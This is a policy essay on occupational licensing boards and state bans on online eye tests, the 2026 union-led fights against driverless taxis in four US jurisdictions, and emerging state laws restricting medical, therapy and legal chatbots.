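Once a licensing law has passed, a board usually administers it. The board may set examinations, discipline practitioners and pursue people who work without a licence. It often has to interpret the occupation's *scope of practice*, the tasks that the law reserves for practitioners or allows them to do.

Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, read the statutes behind all 1,790 state licensing boards. The law requires 1,515 of them, or 85%, to have a majority of members who currently practise the profession they regulate. Minutes from more than 80 boards showed that professionals had even more control in practice, because seats for the public were often empty. Connecticut left a public seat on its board for shorthand reporters vacant for five years. Only two members, both professionals, attended some meetings of New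 Jersey's six-seat court reporting board.

In *Choosing the Gatekeepers*, a Pacific Legal Foundation report, Slivinski (2022) adds that governors in dozens of states must choose some board members from a list drawn up by the profession's association. The group that lobbied for a law can therefore help select the people who enforce it.

North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of them practising dentists elected by other dentists. In 2003, people who were not dentists began to offer teeth whitening in salons and shopping malls. Dentists complained to the board about the newcomers' lower prices. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the newcomers to stop, and in many of them it warned that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. State law did not say whether whitening counted as dentistry, but the newcomers stopped offering the service. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces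 competition law, accused the board of shutting out competitors. The board replied that federal antitrust law does not apply to a state's actions.

In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the board's claim of antitrust immunity by six votes to three. If people active in an occupation control its board, the board is immune from antitrust law only when it follows a clear state policy and the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not compete in the same market. The mere possibility of review is not enough. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, argued that the board was immune simply because it was a state agency.

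The majority worried that practitioners may confuse their own interests with the state's, but it did not accuse the board's members of bad faith. States may keep such boards, and a board without immunity still wins its case if its rules do not unreasonably restrain trade. Allensworth counted more than a dozen new lawsuits against boards within about two years of the ruling. In one, the telemedicine company Teladoc challenged a Texas rule that required doctors to meet patients in person before treating them remotely.

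### Optometrists against online vision tests

The dental ruling does not cover restrictions that a legislature writes into law, which made things harder for Opternative, a Chicago company later renamed Visibly. Its online test measures the focusing errors that glasses correct. A user stands ten feet from a computer screen and answers questions, as with an ordinary eye chart. The test is free, but for $35 a licensed eye doctor will review the results and decide whether to write a prescription. Users must be aged 18 to 55 and have had a prescription before. The company warns them on its website that the test does not replace an eye examination.

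Optometrists feared that people who renewed prescriptions online would skip in-person eye examinations, which can detect glaucoma, diabetes and other diseases before symptoms appear. State Senator Rick Jones, who sponsored Michigan's ban, had a wife whose sight was saved when an optometrist found a painless bleeding retina in time, according to Review Education Group. Optometrists also stood to lose income from online renewals. Opternative had a commercial interest too, because it had contracts with online sellers of contact lenses and owned one outright.

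Around 2018, mHealthIntelligence listed eleven states and the District of Columbia as prohibiting telehealth in eye exams. Optometrists helped bring about several of the bans. In Indiana, they fought a telemedicine bill until lawmakers added wording that the state's optometric association wanted, according to the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that represents Visibly. In South Carolina, the optometrists' association lobbied for a 2016 law banning prescriptions based solely on automated measurements. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed the bill, calling it a way to "stifle competition for the benefit of a single industry", but legislators overrode her by 98 to 1 in the House and 39 to 3 in the Senate.

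Doctors were divided. The American Optometric Association's *Patient Victory in South Carolina Decision To Dismiss Baseless Opternative Lawsuit* (2018) points out that South Carolina's medical association supported the law. But Americans for Vision Care Innovation (2018), a coalition against such bans, wrote that ophthalmologists generally opposed them. People who wanted to renew a prescription cheaply had some organised support, at least in Washington State, where the advocacy group Consumer Action signed the coalition's letter against a similar bill.

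Opternative sued South Carolina in October 2016 and spent almost six years establishing that it was entitled to bring the case. In January 2026, the South Carolina Supreme Court upheld the law Opternative had challenged, in *Opternative, Inc. v. South Carolina Board of Medical Examiners*. Under the lenient standard that applies to economic regulation, a challenger must disprove every conceivable justification for a law. Two experts had described diseases that only an examination would reveal and the damage that badly fitting contact lenses can do to the cornea. The judges acknowledged that the experts' statements also partly supported the opposite conclusion, but held that the law had a reasonable enough basis.

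The court therefore did not find that the test was dangerous. Its opinion cites no patient harmed by the test, although Opternative had operated in South Carolina for two years and by then offered the test in 35 states. Heartland Daily News reports that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the test in August 2022, after the company argued that it would supplement in-person examinations. The clearance does not settle whether users skip those examinations. A ban might not lead people to have them either, since someone who cannot renew a prescription online might keep wearing old glasses. Comparing rates of late-diagnosed eye disease in states with and without bans would help, but the opinion mentions no such study.

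Legislators could have chosen a narrower rule that let people renew their prescriptions online if a doctor had examined their eyes recently. One of the two experts said that eye doctors very rarely measure focusing errors without also doing an examination, unless they have done one within the past year. In 2018, FTC staff objected to Washington State's bill partly because it might require a full examination regardless of the patient's history.

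The FTC had supported the optometrists in Massachusetts, where they were the newcomers. It favoured a bill that would let them treat glaucoma with medication, and its staff argued that this could give patients quicker and cheaper care. Optometrists who seek to widen their scope of practice thus make much the same case for competition that Opternative made against them.

The South Carolina judges ended by saying they were confident that legislators would keep the law under review as AI develops. That seems optimistic, because legislators have repealed few licensing rules since 1870.

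### Whether licensing improves quality

The best evidence that licensing has a benefit comes from midwifery. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, compared states and cities that introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940. Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by about 7%. At a rate of 600 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, that would mean 42 fewer deaths.

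*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) examines a platform for hiring people to do home repairs and improvements, and finds little benefit from licensing. A worker's licence appeared on the site only after the platform had verified it, so the study could compare customers' choices before and after it appeared. Prices and reviews influenced whom customers hired, but the licence made hardly any difference. In a separate survey, only about 1% of customers mentioned a licence among their reasons for choosing someone. Stricter state licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with better reviews or more repeat business.

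These findings are compatible because a customer can tell whether a tap still drips, but few mothers in 1910 could judge whether a midwife knew how to prevent infection. Reviews are still a poor measure of hidden dangers, such as wiring that causes a fire years later. The home-services study also compares stricter rules with looser ones, so it does not show what would happen if states stopped licensing electricians.

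Adding to a licensing requirement may achieve less than introducing it. In 1988 the professional body for accountants in the United States voted to raise the higher education needed to qualify from four years to five. American Action Forum's *FTC Set to Examine Occupational Licensing* cites research that the change cut the number of first-time candidates for the qualifying exam by 15%, with no discernible effect on their written communication or on how many stayed in public accounting. These measures of quality are narrow, but the results fit the assumption in Carollo and colleagues' model that each addition to training is worth less to customers than the last.

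### The argument over licensing

Allensworth's main complaint in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025) is that members of licensing boards know their profession well but are not experts in regulation and do not see how it slows the adoption of technology. She watched Tennessee's board for alarm installers pursue a programmer who sold schools and hospitals an AI system for recognising the faces of people barred from the premises. The board decided that this was close enough to installing alarms to need a licence. By the programmer's account, getting one would have taken months, and competitors caught up in the meantime. Allensworth expects lawyers' regulators to face a similar question about chatbots, and hopes they will let AI do more of the simple work.

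She also cites an estimate that licensing costs American consumers at least $116 billion a year. Practitioners receive this money as higher pay, so whether all of it counts as a loss depends on how one values their gain.

The legal scholars Frank Pasquale and Sandeep Vaheesan defend licensing. In *The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 1)*, they argue that as unions have declined, licences have become one of the few ways for workers to gain bargaining power. They ask whether a town is better off with 100 hairdressers earning $10,000 each than with 50 earning $20,000. Higher pay may also attract more committed people. In *Part 2*, they add that governments create markets through property and contract law, so there is no natural market for a licence to distort.

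The hairdressing example illustrates where the two sides disagree. Total pay is $1 million either way, but when the trade is smaller, 50 people have lost the work they would have chosen, and customers pay the same total for fewer haircuts. A union wins higher wages from an employer, whereas customers, some of them poor, pay for a self-employed hairdresser's raise. Pasquale and Vaheesan concede that some licensing rules may hurt marginalised groups and need correcting, but they object to treating the whole system as a racket.

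They also believe that some occupations need stricter rules, and point to 43 deaths over ten years in Virginia's unlicensed day-care facilities. Without the number of children in those facilities, or the death rate in licensed ones, the figure cannot show that licences would have saved lives. The midwifery results support their view better.

Much of Allensworth's criticism would hold whatever effect licensing has on wages, because a state can license an occupation without letting its members run the licensing board. She recommends active state supervision and more seats for people outside the profession. Those reforms might have helped the teeth whiteners of North Carolina and the programmer in Tennessee, but they would not have prevented South Carolina's ban on the online vision test, which elected legislators imposed themselves.

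## Driverless taxis in New York, Massachusetts, Washington and Minneapolis

Elected officials also decided four disputes over driverless taxis in 2026. In New York, Massachusetts and Washington, DC, Waymo needed new legislation to carry passengers without a human driver, and the legislation failed in all three places, as drivers and their unions had wanted. They had less success in Minneapolis, where the city council voted to require a human monitor in every robotaxi but the mayor vetoed the rule.

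### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul's budget proposal in January would have let towns and cities outside New York City opt into robotaxi pilots. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles would have set the conditions, and each company it selected would have paid $1 million. Hochul withdrew the plan on 19 February, before either chamber of the legislature had published its response to the budget. Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) quotes a political strategist, Jack O'Donnell, who called such an early retreat "almost unprecedented".

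The plan left out New York City, but drivers there opposed it anyway. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance represents more than 20,000 taxi and rideshare drivers, and its director, Bhairavi Desai, expected drivers who lost work upstate to look for it in the city. Both sides evidently saw upstate service as a step toward operating in the city. Desai said Waymo would be naive to settle for "a couple of cars in Rochester" when most of the jobs are in the city. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had said a week earlier that starting elsewhere in the state would help the company "grow more fans", according to Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*.

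The Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' group that Uber supports, also welcomed Governor Hochul's withdrawal of her robotaxi plan and backs a statewide ban on robotaxis. Uber had spent more than $3 million on advertisements for her plan to lower car insurance premiums, and its chief executive had donated to her campaign. These ties do not show that Uber asked her to drop the robotaxi plan. Her spokesman said only that talks with legislators and others had shown too little support for it.

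Upstate residents had the most to gain from the expansion. Semafor's *NY Gov. Hochul nixes plans for Waymo expansion* (2026) notes that Rochester, Buffalo and Albany depend more on cars than New York City, where public transport is good and a rideshare car arrives within five minutes. Business groups and disability advocates criticised Governor Hochul's withdrawal of the plan, but upstate had no robotaxi riders to join them. Waymo continued testing in New York City with a specialist behind the wheel. WGY's *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget* (2026) reports that a coalition called the People First Transportation Alliance now wants a law requiring a human driver in every vehicle.

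### Massachusetts

Massachusetts legislators had two rival sets of bills before them. The industry-backed set would have licensed driverless vehicles, treated the driving system as the legal driver and stopped towns from banning it. The unions' set would have required a human operator in any autonomous vehicle carrying passengers or goods. Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025) lists the state police association among the allies of the Teamsters, the union of truck and delivery drivers that led the campaign for a human operator.

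The industry's bill required a human operator in driverless trucks. That might have separated the Teamsters, who had trucking jobs to protect, from the app drivers, who did not. But Worcester Business Journal's *Union pushes back against bill blocking municipalities from banning autonomous cars* reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, asked legislators to remove the requirement. This gave the Teamsters good reason to doubt that a concession on trucks would last.

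The unions' own bill also stalled in March, when a committee sent the House version to what MASSterList's *Speed bump for Waymo* calls a "dead-end study". That month Labor United Against Waymo, a coalition that includes the App Drivers Union, the Machinists, 32BJ SEIU and a Teamsters local, published a poll of 500 voters. Three-quarters opposed allowing driverless vehicles, and 68% wanted a human safety operator on board. Waymo replied with a petition in favour of allowing them, signed by more than 40,000 people. The coalition paid for its poll, and a petition counts only supporters. But in a February poll by the Pew Research Center, which has no stake in the dispute, 71% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car.

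The governor's economic development secretary, Eric Paley, an early investor in Uber, then tried to legalise driverless services through an economic development bill, the Mass Wins Act. He had called Waymo's crash record a "moral imperative" and compared refusing the cars to withholding a vaccine to protect emergency-room workers' jobs, according to State House News Service's *Industry Seeks Massachusetts Foothold for Driverless Cars* (2026). Labour leaders who met Paley in April and May were not persuaded. They feared for union jobs and expected driverless vehicles to spread to trucking and public transport, according to Bennett's *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback* (2026). The administration left the provision out of the bill, and neither chamber added it.

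Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, gives much of the credit to the App Drivers Union. The state certified it in late May as the representative of nearly 70,000 drivers, the first union of its kind in the country. When Governor Maura Healey spoke at the celebration, someone behind her held up a sign reading "Waymo Keep Out", according to MASSterList's *Healey scores union points*. Healey was seeking re-election and wanted union support. But the new union added numbers to a coalition that was already strong. The meetings with Paley had begun before certification, and the Teamsters and the state labour federation had opposed driverless vehicles for at least a year.

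### Washington, DC

Washington, D.C., allows companies to test autonomous vehicles only with an operator on board. In May, Councilmember Charles Allen introduced a bill to permit commercial driverless service, with high fees and a small fleet. More than 80 people and organisations testified at a July hearing that lasted about ten hours. *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026) reports that companies, business associations and community groups mostly supported the bill but disliked its limits, while unions and rideshare drivers mostly opposed it. Opponents said the District's roughly 35,000 gig workers could lose work.

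Three unions, representing UPS delivery drivers, building service workers and transit workers, sent members to testify against the bill. Velazquez (2026) quotes Bill Davis, president of the UPS drivers' Teamsters local, calling the bill "very broad". Few of these workers drive taxis, so a rule limited to passenger cars would not have threatened most of them directly.

Allen unveiled a revised version on 10 November. It offered companies lower fees and drivers the right to unionize and bargain collectively, a right no other American city had tried to combine with robotaxi permits. Rideshare drivers generally lack that right under federal law because companies class them as independent contractors. The table draws on accounts by Rogers, Fischer and Reinstein, and the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

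| Term | May version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Application fee | $1 million | $15,000 |
| Permit fee | $5 million | $750 per vehicle |
| Charge per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Fleet cap | 200 per operator, which the transport department could later raise | 200 per operator and 800 citywide, which only a new law could raise |
| Retraining for drivers | Half of the mileage charge | A quarter of all fees after costs, for three years |
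| Right to organise | None | Rideshare drivers and contractors who maintain the vehicles |

Taxi drivers fared worst. A summary of the May bill, *B26 0684 Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026), promised training for both taxi and rideshare drivers. But the legal text mentioned only rideshare drivers, as Sierra Club's *DC Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Needs Stronger Protections for Transit* (2026) pointed out. The retraining fund in the November version was also for rideshare drivers, who had displaced many taxi drivers a decade earlier.

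A council committee voted down the revised bill on 12 November, two days after it appeared (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). A month earlier, Janeese Lewis George, a councilmember who was expected to become mayor, had written in a post that rushing legalisation was irresponsible when AI was about to displace workers (quoted in Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*). Even if the bill had passed, paid rides would probably not have begun before 2028, by Rogers' estimate.

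### Minneapolis

Minnesota has no state law on autonomous cars, so the drivers' allies in Minneapolis needed new legislation to restrict them. Four council members proposed that every autonomous vehicle carry a licensed driver as a "safety monitor", with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and that companies pay these monitors at least the minimum wage. The sponsors cited safety and the possible loss of work for Uber and Lyft drivers, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026).

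Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban" in Rogelberg (2026), *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*. The description is fair, because a robotaxi costs more to build than an ordinary car and an operator recovers the extra cost by not paying a driver. An operator that must pay one anyway has little reason to enter the market. The monitors' jobs might therefore never exist, and the proposal would instead benefit app drivers, who would keep passengers they would otherwise have lost to Waymo.

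The council passed the ordinance on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey defended his veto the next day (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). An attempt to override the veto failed on 15 October, when seven members voted for it and five against, two votes short of the nine needed. The sponsors say they will try again. Neighbouring St. Paul has asked its planning commission to study possible rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protection (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*).

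### The Teamsters' campaign

The Teamsters are pursuing the same demand nationally. Williams (2026) reports in *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* that by May 2026, labour groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had blocked bills to help autonomous-vehicle developers in at least eight states. A Teamsters spokesman promised to fight any such bill unless it required a human operator and let local communities make their own rules.

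Getting the requirement into law has been harder. In 2023 the California legislature passed a Teamsters-sponsored bill to keep human safety drivers in heavy autonomous trucks for at least five years. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying existing regulation was sufficient. A bill has to get past committees, two chambers and a governor, and opponents can stop it at any of those stages. Unions therefore have an easier task where the law already keeps driverless cars out, because they only have to block a bill at one stage rather than get one through them all.

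### How app drivers became insiders

In *Regulating Uber* (2018), the political scientist Kathleen Thelen compared how three countries responded to Uber when its drivers were still the newcomers. Uber set off a different argument in each country, and each argument drew in different opponents and allies.

US cities limited the number of taxis, and passengers often disliked the service. Uber typically started operating before regulators had decided what to do about it, then asked its customers to protest when officials tried to restrict it. Taxi companies and their drivers ended up arguing against their own passengers, and most states eventually passed laws that Uber could accept.

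In Germany the argument was over fair competition, because a national law set the terms for carrying paying passengers. Taxi associations could present Uber as breaking rules that everyone else obeyed, and in 2015 a Frankfurt court banned UberPop, Uber's service using drivers without commercial licences. Sweden had deregulated its taxi market in 1990, so Uber could not campaign against a closed trade there, and the dispute centred on whether its drivers paid their taxes. Uber gave up UberPop in Sweden in 2016 but continued with licensed drivers.

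Thelen's comparison helps explain why Waymo has had more trouble than Uber did. Uber could recruit passengers first and fight over the law afterwards, because any driver with a car could start work. Waymo cannot openly send out driverless cars where the law requires a driver, so it has no regular passengers to mobilise in Boston, New York and Washington. Only 5% of Americans in the Pew poll had ridden in a driverless car. Waymo's spokesman Ethan Teicher argues that opinion "completely flips" once people can use the service, and that opponents try to stop them from finding out. If Teicher is right, drivers have to win the fight over the law before Waymo starts carrying paying passengers.

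Drivers now number in the tens of thousands in each large market, and those in Massachusetts have a union. They remain much less secure than the permanent employees in German car plants, because they have no severance pay and Uber can cut their earnings. Little protects them except laws that keep driverless cars away, so they have more reason than most insiders to fight over deployment rules.

### Uber, disabled passengers and road-safety groups

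Uber has supported organisations on both sides. It backs the Independent Drivers Guild, which wants to ban robotaxis from New York. According to an editor's note to Kachwala (2026), *New York Governor Hochul Pulls Robotaxi Expansion Proposal*, Uber and Waymo's sister company Google also help fund the Chamber of Progress, which criticised Hochul's withdrawal and organised the petition in Massachusetts. Supporting both sides fits Uber's interest in robotaxis that take bookings through its own app, but it also means that legislators can't infer what Uber wants from the position of any one group it funds.

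Disabled passengers have different interests in the outcome. The American Foundation for the Blind (2026) writes that rideshare drivers refuse guide dogs so often that some blind people expect not to replace their dog when it retires. Driverless cars would remove that problem, and a law requiring a human operator could bring it back. A robotaxi that cannot carry a wheelchair does not help someone who uses one. Washington's revised bill would have required operators to begin adding accessible vehicles by 2032 and to make them 20% of each fleet by 2034. Until then, wheelchair users would have depended on human drivers, and the bill would also have required the city to end the longer waits they face for taxis and rideshare cars.

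Road-safety and transport groups often sided with the unions, though many asked for different things. In Massachusetts, Pete Wilson of Transportation for Massachusetts objected that the industry's bill required no data reporting from autonomous vehicles and barred state and local performance standards specific to them. Pedestrian and cycling experts worried about extra traffic and about software that might put some pedestrians at greater risk. Requiring a human operator would not address most of these objections, and a requirement to publish crash data would help address several but would not save drivers' jobs.

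### What the crash figures show

On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers. Rogelberg reports that a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's vehicles were involved in crashes at a lower rate than human-driven ones. Insurers fund the institute, and its finding matters because Waymo had produced, or helped produce, most of the earlier figures. In Massachusetts in 2025, for example, Waymo's state policy director told legislators that its cars had 79% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and 88% fewer that caused serious injury, than humans driving the same distance.

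*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) explains how Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. It covers driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. Waymo's crashes come from reports it must file with federal regulators, and the human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes involving similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (margin of error 87% to 99%).

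Insurance claims give a similar result. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, counted claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles. They found two bodily injury claims, compared with the roughly 26 that human drivers would have generated.

These differences are too large to be explained by the company's choice of method, but the data have limits. The human averages include drunk and teenage drivers, so a sober professional would probably compare better. The figures also cover only Waymo, while a law that allows robotaxis usually allows other companies to run them too. They come from Phoenix, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Austin, which get little snow. State Representative Jessica Giannino, a sponsor of the Massachusetts human-operator bill, argues that Boston's roads are unlike those where the cars already work, and the same could be said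 of roads in Minneapolis or Buffalo in winter.

It is also too early to be as confident about deaths. If people die at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths in *n* miles is

e^(−*rn*),

which falls below 5% once *rn* reaches about 3. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. If each car drove 40,000 miles a year, a fleet of 200 would need 31 years. A city that waits for local proof on deaths will wait for decades, so it has to rely on injuries or on evidence from elsewhere.

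Washington's revised bill would have required 75,000 driverless miles in the city before a company could apply for a commercial permit. Human drivers in the Swiss Re comparison had about one injury claim per million miles, so an average driver would have a more than 90% chance of covering 75,000 miles without one. The test therefore could not show that a car was safer than a person, though it could reveal that the car handled Washington's traffic circles badly.

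### Whether a person in the car would help

Low average crash rates can hide particular failures, and Waymo has had several. In May 2025 it recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles after cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers. In December it issued another recall because cars had driven past stopped school buses. The Austin school district had recorded at least 19 such cases. Federal investigators opened a case after a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact.

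During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked streets where the traffic lights had gone out, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said the cars had sent requests for confirmation to remote staff faster than the staff could answer them.

A human monitor would have been most useful in San Francisco, where the cars were stationary and someone on board could have driven them away. An attentive monitor might also have stopped for some of the school buses. In Santa Monica, where the danger appeared suddenly, a monitor would probably have reacted later than the car did.

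Human monitors do not always pay attention. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time for a driver watching the road to act. People tend to lose concentration when they supervise a machine that seldom fails, and these lapses tend to increase as the machine becomes more reliable.

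Other rules would address the known failures more directly. Washington's revised bill would have let the city limit how many cars each remote operator handled and how many hours operators worked, which would reduce the risk of another failure like the one in San Francisco. Officials could also have ordered a company to stop immediately if its vehicles posed an imminent threat, and companies would have had to report serious crashes within 12 hours. For a hazard such as snow, a city could require monitors during a company's first winter and drop the requirement once the cars had shown they could cope.

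As reported, none of the proposals to require a human operator sets a level of safety at which the operator could leave the car. Boston councillors went furthest, with a draft ordinance that would prohibit driverless cars until the city had studied their effect on drivers' employment, and would still require an operator afterward (Bloomberg Law, *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo*, 2025). This makes sense as job protection, but justifying it on safety grounds would mean assuming that no amount of evidence could show the cars are safe without an operator.

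*Testimony on Washington DCs Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports robotaxis, came closest to proposing a limit that would be lifted if results were good. It asked for a cap of at least 600 vehicles, with published, outcome-based thresholds for allowing more. Allen's revision instead removed the transport department's power to raise the cap.

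### Bargaining over entry, or refusing it

Washington offered drivers a retraining fund in return for letting robotaxis in, but the fund would be small. If all 800 permitted cars drove 40,000 miles a year, the mileage charge would raise $2.4 million and the permit fees $600,000. The fund would get a quarter of the total, or $750,000 before the city deducted its costs. Uber estimates that one robotaxi does the work of four drivers, so the cars would replace 3,200 drivers and the fund would hold about $230 for each. Under the May version, the fund's share of the mileage charge alone would have come to $750 per driver.

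The right to organise was worth more, because a union could bargain with Uber over pay whether or not robotaxis came. But drivers in Massachusetts had won that right in a 2024 ballot without accepting robotaxis, and drivers in Washington could reasonably hope to do the same.

Whether they should still have taken the offer depends on how long they can keep robotaxis out. Let *L* be the share of their work they would lose if robotaxis entered without limit, *l* the smaller share they would lose under the cap, and *p* the chance that unlimited entry comes anyway if they refuse. Leaving aside the other benefits, the bargain is better for drivers when

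*p* > *l* / *L*.

The 3,200 drivers are about 9% of the District's 35,000 gig workers. If unlimited entry would eventually take half the work, drivers should accept once they think the chance of unlimited entry is above 18%. Robotaxis already operate in many American cities, so a driver with years left to work might well put the chance higher.

The calculation assumes that the cap would hold. Eight hundred robotaxis would attract thousands of regular passengers, who might press the council to allow more, as Uber's customers once did. A driver who expects this has reason to refuse even a generous offer. Waymo had the opposite worry, that the cap would stay, because the bill would have given its opponents a union before the company could ask the council for a larger fleet.

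A council could ease both worries by deciding in advance how the fleet may grow and what drivers receive as it grows. For example, it could let the cap rise whenever injury rates stay below a published level, and reserve a fixed share of the mileage charge for displaced drivers as long as the fleet is expanding. Companies would then know how safe they had to be to expand, and payments to drivers would grow with the drivers' losses.

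Refusal has done Washington's drivers little harm so far, because the law still keeps driverless taxis off the streets. But refusing has also left them without a retraining fund or the right to organise, and if Congress overrides local limits on robotaxis, they will have nothing left to bargain with.

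## Chatbots that give medical, psychological and legal advice

Chatbots needed no permission to launch, whereas Waymo needed new laws before it could carry passengers in Boston, New York or Washington. People were asking chatbots about symptoms, evictions and panic attacks before most legislators had thought about it. Licensing keeps unqualified people out of therapy, medicine and law, but therapists, doctors and lawyers are now asking for rules on a rival that already has customers, much as taxi owners did after Uber arrived.

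States have tried three types of rule. A *title rule* bars a company from presenting its chatbot as a licensed professional. A *practice ban* bars the chatbot from doing work that the law reserves for professionals, even if the company makes clear that the chatbot is software. *Conditional permission* allows some of that work if the company meets set terms.

### Titles, reserved work and conditions

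Tennessee and Idaho enacted title rules in the same week in spring 2026. MultiState's bulletin *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that both prohibit chatbots from representing themselves as qualified mental health professionals. California's title rule, AB 489, took effect in January 2026 and covers health professions generally. It bars companies from using a protected professional title in an AI system's advertising or replies, or implying that a licensed person is giving the advice. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) notes that each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation and that a licensing board can go to court to stop violations.

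In August 2025, Illinois adopted a practice ban, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which prohibits anyone from offering therapy except through a licensed professional. The professional may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing. They may also use it for supplementary work, such as keeping notes and tracking a client's progress, but only with disclosure and consent. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada's AB 406, in force since July 2025, combines a title rule with a practice ban. It prohibits AI companies from programming a system to provide any service within a mental health professional's scope of practice.

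Utah's 2025 law allows a company to offer a mental health chatbot if it discloses that the chatbot is an AI system before the first conversation, again when a user returns after more than a week, and whenever a user asks. A company can also gain some legal protection by filing a policy that covers, among other things, testing and the involvement of licensed therapists in development.

Suppose a man who has panic attacks asks a chatbot for help. It tells him that it is an AI system, then teaches him a breathing exercise. Title rules like those in Tennessee and Idaho allow this whether the exercise is good or bad, and Utah allows it because the chatbot disclosed that it is an AI system. In Illinois, whether it is legal depends on what the company is selling, since the act exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A company that advertises a therapy chatbot breaks the law,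 but one that offers a general assistant probably does not, even if both chatbots give the same answer.

### New York's liability bill

New York's S7263, sponsored by State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, would restrict the advice chatbots give, as well as whether they pose as professionals. Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes operative wording that would bar "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws already stop an unlicensed person from giving. The bill's stated target is narrower: chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals, including lawyers, physicians and engineers. Companies would have to tell users conspicuously that they were dealing with AI, but the notice would not shield the companies from liability. A user could sue whoever owned, operated or deployed the chatbot for actual damages, and for legal costs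 if the violation was wilful.

Someone who received accurate advice has no damages to claim, so in principle the right to sue penalises only bad advice. But a company has to decide whether its chatbot will answer before knowing which answers will be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot answers a million questions about eviction, that 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong, and that each wrong answer costs a tenant $2,000. If each correct answer is worth $50 to the tenant who gets it, tenants gain almost $50 million from the correct answers and lose $2 million from the errors. But a company that earns a few cents per question would stop answering, because it would owe an average of $2 per question in damages.

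A lawyer who made mistakes at the same rate and charged $200 for the advice could easily absorb the $2. The company could charge $3 a question, and most tenants would still be better off, although some could not or would not pay. So the liability falls hardest on free services, which are often the only ones available to people who cannot afford a lawyer. But unlike a title rule, liability gives the company a reason to reduce its errors.

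The bill reached its third reading in the state Senate on 4 March 2026, but in early May it still needed the approval of both chambers and the governor. Dechert thinks the fate of a similar Virginia bill, HB 669, may be instructive. That bill would also have covered many professions and let users sue, and it never got out of committee. A pending New Hampshire bill, SB 640, would cover all licensed professions but would not give users the right to sue.

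### Who wanted SB 903 in California

State Representative Bob Morgan sponsored the Illinois act, and the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed it. In January 2026 State Senator Steve Padilla introduced a similar bill in California, SB 903, which by April carried the Illinois act's name. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as having adopted similar laws that year. This rapid spread fits the older pattern of states copying each other's licensing rules.

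SB 903 had four sponsors outside the legislature. Two were professional associations, for psychologists and for marriage and family therapists. The others were the California Behavioral Health Association, which represents organisations that provide care, and the National Union of Healthcare Workers, which represents workers at such organisations. This was a cross-class coalition, and Senator Steve Padilla was open about its mixed motives. According to So, he said the bill would protect consumers and also protect professionals from being replaced by AI. His office said in a statement that AI could be a tool for professionals but that "it cannot be the professional itself."

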